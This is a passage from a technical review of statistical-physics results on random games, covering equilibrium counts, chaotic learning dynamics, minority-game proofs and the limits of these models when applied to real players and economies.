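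$$\Sigma = 2\ln\!\Big[\Phi(t)+\tfrac12 e^{-t^2/2}\Big].$$

This is largest at t = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, where Σ = 0.282 and players use about 32% of their options. If Γ is not zero, the conditions for the two players are no longer independent, and Berg and Weigt handle this with a few extra parameters. Solving their equations gives the following, with payoffs in units of the typical size of one table entry:

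| Γ | Σ | Equilibria at N = 50, roughly | Options used | Payoff to each player at N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.19 | 10⁴ | 36% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 10⁶ | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 × 10⁷ | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 7 × 10⁷ | 30% | 0.32 |

As the players' interests align, more cells of the payoff table are good for both of them, so they concentrate on fewer options and earn more. For every Γ above −1, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with N, though more slowly than the proven upper bound of about e^(0.955N).

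These figures come from averaging the number of equilibria directly. Berg's *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* uses replicas to average the logarithm and finds Σ = 0.358 at Γ = 1 instead of 0.362, so averaging the number causes little error here. Berg tested the stability of replica symmetry only at Γ = 0, where it held. His enumeration of all equilibria at N = 18 confirms that their number rises with Γ, although games this small differ noticeably from the large-N limit.

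The equilibria that players would prefer are rare. Berg and Weigt show that the number of pure equilibria scales as N^(2Γ/(1+Γ)), which tends to zero for negative Γ, averages 1 at Γ = 0 and is proportional to N at Γ = 1. With N = 50 and Γ = 1 there are about 25 pure equilibria. By their formula, the typical payoff in these is about 2.5, compared with 0.32 in the tens of millions of mixed equilibria, so an equilibrium picked at random would almost certainly be one with a low payoff. Two players who share a payoff table and can talk would choose its largest entry.

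### When two players learn

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, let two players learn by the logit rule in games like these. Each player responds to the other's current probabilities and forgets old scores at the rate λ. Galla and Farmer scale the payoffs so that incentives stay the same size as N grows. For payoffs of typical size 1, their values of λ must be divided by √N.

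At Γ = 0, we can calculate when the players settle. Let x_i be N times the probability of option i, and let h_i be its payoff. At rest x_i = e^((h_i − θ)/λ), where θ makes the average x_i equal to 1. The payoffs h_i follow a bell curve whose variance q is the average squared x of the opponent, so ln x has variance s² = q/λ². A quantity of this kind with average 1 has average square e^(s²), which must also equal q. Therefore

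$$\lambda^2 = \frac{e^{s^2}}{s^2}.$$

The right side has a minimum of e ≈ 2.72 at s² = 1, so no such resting state exists if λ is below √e ≈ 1.65. With 50 options and payoffs of typical size 1, the limit is 0.23. This limit falls as the game becomes more competitive, and at Γ = −1 the players settle at any positive λ.

The state they settle into is far from an equilibrium. At the limit they still use every option, and the same formulas give each a payoff of about 0.23 at N = 50, close to the 0.25 of a typical equilibrium. But either player could earn more than twice as much by always choosing the best option against the other's mixture.

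Galla and Farmer simulated games with 50 options at values of Γ from −1 to 0. Above the limit, the probabilities usually converge. Below it, they follow cycles or chaotic paths, where tiny differences at the start lead to completely different futures. An option's probability can fall to 10⁻⁷² and later become large again. The chaos involves the most independent directions of movement at Γ ≈ −0.6 with long memories, but Galla and Farmer do not explain why. When Γ is positive and memories are long, players settle in one of many resting states, depending on where they started. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even with two options per player, but that chaos is simpler and should be easier to forecast.

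Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because nobody could forecast such high-dimensional chaos from past play. Their simulations cover only one family of learning rules, so they support a narrower claim. The conjecture is about players who learn only from experience. Berg and Weigt found equilibria of games with 50 options using the Lemke–Howson algorithm, so players who know both payoff tables can compute an equilibrium of a game this size.

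Galla and Farmer also cite experiments in which people's choices suggest λ ≈ 0.03 on average, which could put real learners in the chaotic regime. They caution that those games had few options. The comparison also depends on how the payoffs in the experiments were scaled, because λ has the units of a payoff.

### More than two players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extend the calculation to p players. Every combination of choices has its own random payoff for each player, unlike in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, where payoffs are sums over pairs. At Γ = 0 the limit becomes

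$$\lambda = \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. With three or more players, even a fully zero-sum game has a range of positive λ in which learning fails to settle. The region of instability at negative Γ grows like √p, and Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behaviour may be normal in games with many players.

Simulations could test this only in small games, because a game with ten players and ten options each already needs 10¹¹ payoffs. With two players and 50 options, the simulations match the predicted limit well. With five players and four options, learning settles at somewhat smaller λ than the theory predicts.

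The conclusion also depends on how we compare games of different sizes. Sanders and colleagues multiply the payoffs by √N for each added player to keep the incentives from vanishing. If the payoffs keep a typical size of 1 instead, the limit is √(e(p − 1)) divided by N^((p−1)/2). With 50 options, it falls from 0.23 for two players to 0.05 for three, because each option's payoff averages over many more combinations of the others' choices. At λ = 0.1, three players who mix widely would therefore settle, while two would not. Adding players makes learning less stable only if payoffs grow enough to keep the differences between options from averaging out.

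## Where the exact solutions stop applying

The formulas in the previous sections hold for infinitely many players, for tables or payoffs drawn independently at random, and for players who follow a particular learning rule. Many also rest on unproved steps. Some of these conditions hardly matter in practice, but violating others changes the outcome completely.

### What has a proof

For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet, mathematicians have found proofs that avoid the replica method's unproved step to n = 0. Francesco Guerra took the first big step by proving that the average of (1/N) log Z never exceeds the replica-symmetric value, at any temperature and for any number of spins. For the game with fully reciprocal couplings, this bound limits the best average payoff to 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.596, slightly above the true value of 1.526. Guerra then proved that Parisi's formula is also an upper bound,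 and in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that the formula is exact. Dmitry Panchenko later proved another of Parisi's predictions, that among any three copies the two smallest overlaps are equal.

*Replica symmetry of the minimum matching* (Wästlund, 2012) proves that the replica-symmetric prediction is also correct for another problem, pairing up points at the lowest total cost when the costs are random. The proof turns the problem into a game.

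The minority game allows a shorter argument because H has only one valley. In *Symbol Error Rate Performance of Box-relaxation Decoders in Massive MIMO*, Thrampoulidis, Xu and Hassibi (2017) studied how to recover a radio message of +1s and −1s from noisy measurements by finding the numbers between −1 and +1 that fit the measurements best. Minimising H is the same kind of problem, with the mean choices as the unknown numbers, the differences ξ between each player's tables as the entries of the random measurement matrix, and the fixed part Ω of the attendance as the noise.

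Their main tool, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, compares a minimisation that involves a whole random matrix with one that involves only two random lists. If the matrix entries are Gaussian and the problem is convex, both have the same minimum in the limit. For the game, the simpler problem is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha H}{N}} = \min_{m}\; \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\alpha(1+Q)} - \frac1N\sum_i z_i m_i\Big\},$$

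where the z_i are independent standard normal numbers and Q is the average of m_i². The couplings have disappeared, and each player can be treated separately. The best choice is m_i = z_i/ζ, cut off at ±1, with α/ζ² = 1 + Q. This is exactly the replica solution. The minimum is (α − (1 − φ))/ζ, where φ is the share of frozen players, and at α = 1 this gives H/N = 0.148 as before. At α = 0.3374 the minimum reaches zero, and below that value H/N stays at zero.

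This result covers tables of Gaussian numbers. Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, prove that the minimum of such a sum of squares is the same for any independent entries with the same mean and variance, provided that they are not too prone to extreme values. The unknowns may lie in any bounded set. H has the required form when the unknowns are the frequencies with which players use their tables, so the Gaussian result carries over to tables of +1s and −1s. Together the two results amount to a proof of the replica formula for H, although nobody seems to have written it out for the game.

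The argument does not give the volatility σ², which depends on how players switch over time. It also fails for players who allow for their own influence (κ > 0), because the extra term in their energy function makes it non-convex. The theorem's lower bound still holds, because it follows from an older inequality by Yehoram Gordon that does not need convexity. If every player uses a single table, the waste per player is at least (1 − 1/√(πα))² when α exceeds 1/π, or 0.19 at α = 1. Marsili and colleagues had found the same bound by an approximate replica calculation. The replica-symmetric value at κ = 1 is therefore a correct lower bound on the waste, though it is too low as an estimate.

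The equations for learning over time have less rigorous support. *Dynamical solution of the on-line minority game* derives exact large-N equations for players who update after every round, and these equations also cover the early rounds and the phase below the transition. The derivation was checked by simulation but is not a rigorous proof, and Heimel and Coolen also had to assume a steady state to get long-run results from such equations. The nearest theorem is about a model of a magnet, a version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with continuous spins. In the 1990s Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet proved that, over any fixed period, each spin in this model behaves like a single self-consistent spin.

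### Finite crowds and long times

The infinite-size formulas are accurate for most quantities even in quite small games. Challet and colleagues found that their formula for H matched simulations of a bar with 60 seats and only four signals.

The formulas are least reliable near the phase transition. Each player's scores contain noise from the fluctuating attendance, and the noise is correlated between players whose tables overlap. Close to the transition there is little left to predict, so this shared noise can outweigh the systematic differences between tables. Chakraborti and colleagues estimate that this happens when

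$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{0.39}{\sqrt P}.$$

The exact formulas put this point at α ≈ 0.40 with 64 signals (about 160 players) and at α ≈ 0.37 with 1,024 signals (about 2,800 players). This explains why the waste is lowest near α = 0.4 in simulations of ordinary size, although the transition is at 0.3374. The gap shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many players.

Long-run predictions can depend on whether we let the number of players or the number of rounds go to infinity first. In the crowd with a uniform coupling at J₀/λ = 1.5, the mean choice is 0.86 or −0.86. Suppose that players revise their choices one at a time, each responding to the others' current choices. Occasionally, enough players switch by chance to tip the crowd to the other side. For N players, the waiting time for this grows roughly like e^(0.115N) rounds, where a round gives each player one revision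 on average. That is about 10 rounds for 20 players, 100,000 for 100 players and 10⁵⁰ for 1,000.

If N goes to infinity before time does, the crowd never changes sides and its mean choice stays at 0.86 or −0.86. If time goes to infinity first, the crowd spends half its time on each side and its mean choice over time is 0. Both results are exact, but the first is useful for 1,000 people and the second for 20.

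The solutions of the minority game take N to infinity first. Above the transition the order probably makes no difference, since there is only one resting state. Marsili and Challet considered a similar swap, between the limits of many players and very sharp choices. They saw no reason for the order to matter, and the deviations in their simulations vanished as N grew.

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the order in which the number of players and the time go to infinity can matter greatly. When reciprocity is partial, small groups of players often settled in simulations where the equations for infinitely many players predict endless change. One reason is that a small group can find an equilibrium by chance. At Γ = 0.5, about one in e^(0.57N) combinations of strategies is a pure equilibrium, where N is the number of players. A random search would find one after about 90,000 steps with 20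 players, but only after about 10²⁵ steps with 100. Real learners search better, but their search may also take exponentially long. Bouchaud compares such cases to diamond, which should turn into graphite but does so too slowly for anyone to see. He concludes that economists should treat whether an equilibrium exists and whether players can reach it as separate questions.

### Which games resemble the random family

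The formulas need only the mean and variance of the table entries because attendance on each signal is a sum of many small, independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum depends on little else. The formulas can therefore fail when the contributions are dependent or a few of them are very large.

Suppose everybody stays out on half of the signals, and every table bets √2 units instead of 1 on the other half. Each entry still has mean 0 and variance 1, and entries are still uncorrelated between players. But only half of the signals now matter, so a game with α = 1 behaves like an ordinary game with α = 0.5, and its predictability is 0.028N instead of 0.148N. Han and Shen construct a similar counterexample in statistics, where the entries within each row of data are uncorrelated but not independent. In their example, even ordinary least squares has a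 different error from the Gaussian prediction.

Clusters of similar players have an even larger effect. If players come in groups of five who share the same two tables, each group acts like one player with five times the weight. At α = 0.2, the standard formula gives H = 0, which predicts an unpredictable game. With the groups, the effective information ratio is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and H is 5 × 0.148 = 0.74 per player, so an outsider could forecast a large part of the attendance. Such clusters could easily form among investors who read the same newsletter.

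Other kinds of correlation only change the numbers. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a version in which a player's two tables agree on each signal with probability c instead of 1/2. The same calculation works with a larger or smaller fixed part Ω, and it puts the transition here:

| Probability c that a player's two tables agree | Critical α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
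| 0.75 | 0.16 |

Replica methods can also handle players of different sizes if no single player matters too much. *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (2014) uses them to solve a minority game with groups of players of different weights, each group making up a fixed share of the population. A few very large players can violate this condition. If 1,000 players bet one unit each and one player bets 30, the large player accounts for 900/1,900, or nearly half, of the variance of attendance under random choice. The outcome then depends on which strategy tables that player happens to have. When sizes follow a power law with infinite variance, the largest player keeps a sizeable share of the total variance however many others join. Self-averaging fails, so no single formula describes almost every game.

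Changing the payoffs can also remove the phase transition, which depends on all players responding to the same P average attendances and trying together to bring them to zero. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, this mechanism fails if different players respond to different totals, if they discount past payoffs, or if very unequal constants are added to their payoffs.

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game is limited to cases where every player affects every other. Garnier-Brun and colleagues chose this so they could use known results about the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet. They say sparse connections would probably be more realistic for an economy, but they expect many of their conclusions to hold qualitatively there too.

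### Real histories and random signals

In 1999, Andrea Cavagna introduced the use of random signals in place of the true record of past results. This works when the true record behaves like a series of coin tosses. Each week the newest result enters the record and the oldest drops out. If the two possible results are equally likely each week, whatever the record, all 2^k records of length k are equally common in the long run.

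Below the transition this condition holds, because average attendance is balanced on every signal. Above it, some records lead to one side winning more often, so the frequencies are unequal. Marsili and colleagues found in simulations that this inequality seemed to vanish as the number of signals grew, and concluded that real and random histories give the same results in a large game. Chakraborti and colleagues report that later work found different values of σ²/N for random, periodic and real histories, a difference that finite-size effects had hidden in the earlier simulations. Physicists have since solved the dynamics with real histories, so the simplification is no longer necessary, although the solution is much harder.

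In the El Farol bar with biased tables, records can become much less varied. Suppose attendance is below capacity in 80% of weeks, independently of the record. With a memory of six weeks, a record of six quiet weeks occurs 26% of the time, instead of once in 64 weeks. Challet and colleagues measure the variety of records by their entropy, which in this case is equivalent to having about 20 equally common records instead of 64. For 100 customers, the effective α falls from 0.64 to about 0.20. In their simulations, all records were about equally common only where H was close to zero in the game with random signals.

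The replacement also fails for players who allow fully for their own influence, because their play soon locks the sequence of records into a cycle of roughly √P records. Each record determines the next, so the sequence repeats as soon as any record recurs. After t rounds without a repetition, the chance that the next record is an old one is about t/P, so a repetition is likely after roughly √P rounds. If records followed each other as in a random map, 1,024 signals would give cycles of about 20 records on average. Marsili and colleagues expect the same locking for intermediate κ, above a threshold that depends on α, but they did not calculate it.

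### How people play

People playing a minority game may not behave like the players in the theory. Leady's experiments, in which attendance averaged about 60%, are a weak test because an unbiased crowd reaches the correct average without learning. A stronger test would compare the volatility with its predicted value.

Such a test would take a long time. For simulated players who always use their better table, Chakraborti and colleagues recommend 200P rounds of play before measuring and another 200P for the measurement, and probably more near the transition. With a memory of three rounds, P is 8, so 11 people would have to play 3,200 rounds, which would take over 13 hours at 15 seconds per round. The theory also assumes infinitely many players, and 11 is very few.

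The solutions also assume that players judge whole tables. Marsili and colleagues ask why players who know the signal would do this instead of choosing separately for every signal. They answer that people simplify complicated decisions, but they doubt that this applies to traders in financial markets. With only eight signals, people could well learn a separate response to each, and the game would split into eight independent games with one signal each. For α = 8/11, the formulas for two tables give a waste of about 0.26N, whereas slow learners who treat each signal separately and start without preferences would waste about N. An experimenter could hand out the tables and force people to use them, but this would test only the learning rule.

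The learning rule is uncertain too. Chakraborti and colleagues criticise the literature for mostly studying variants of the logit rule, although many researchers think that Q-learning describes people better. In simulations of players who use Q-learning to choose between tables, the fluctuations look much like those at a Nash equilibrium, though nobody has checked this accurately. With a single signal, Q-learning leads to the best possible split.

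Very simple rules can also do well. In one rule that Chakraborti and colleagues describe, winners stay where they are and each loser switches with probability

$$p = \frac{|A|-1}{N+|A|}.$$

If 101 players split 55 to 46, the difference |A| is 9 and each of the 55 losers switches with probability 7.3%. On average four of them switch, which would give the ideal split of 51 to 50. The actual number varies by chance, but the errors shrink quickly from round to round. The time to reach the ideal split grows only like log log N, so the players reach it far faster than any learner with tables could. However, they must know N and the exact attendance, and they must all follow the rule.

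The solution of the dynamic equations relies on the score gap of a frozen player growing forever. If players forget even a little, as real players surely do, no gap grows forever. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the equations for the effective single player remain exact with forgetting, but that nobody has found a way to extract the long-run state from them. The replica method still works in some cases that have an energy function.

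### Named players and measured games

In the minority game at α = 1, players lose an average of 0.346 points per round, but the cavity argument shows that they share this loss unevenly. Players who always use one table lose only about 0.06 on average, those who keep switching lose about 0.56, and roughly a fifth of all players make a profit. The formula doesn't predict which group a particular player will be in, because that depends on how their two tables match the average attendance on every signal, and so on everybody else's tables.

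Someone who knew all the tables could find the minimum of H for the actual game without the formula. H has a single valley, so a computer can do this quickly, and above the transition the minimum gives every player's mean choice. The formula would then be useful only for checking whether the game was typical.

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, even small errors in the measured couplings can change which players win and lose. A planner with approximate couplings could still find an arrangement with a high average payoff, but could not predict whether a particular firm would do well.

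Nobody has yet fitted these models closely to a real economy. Bouchaud describes his non-equilibrium models, which include the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, as plausible scenarios rather than calibrated theories. Economic data show more volatility than standard models explain, but he says there is no "smoking gun", meaning a precise prediction of these models that the data clearly confirm.
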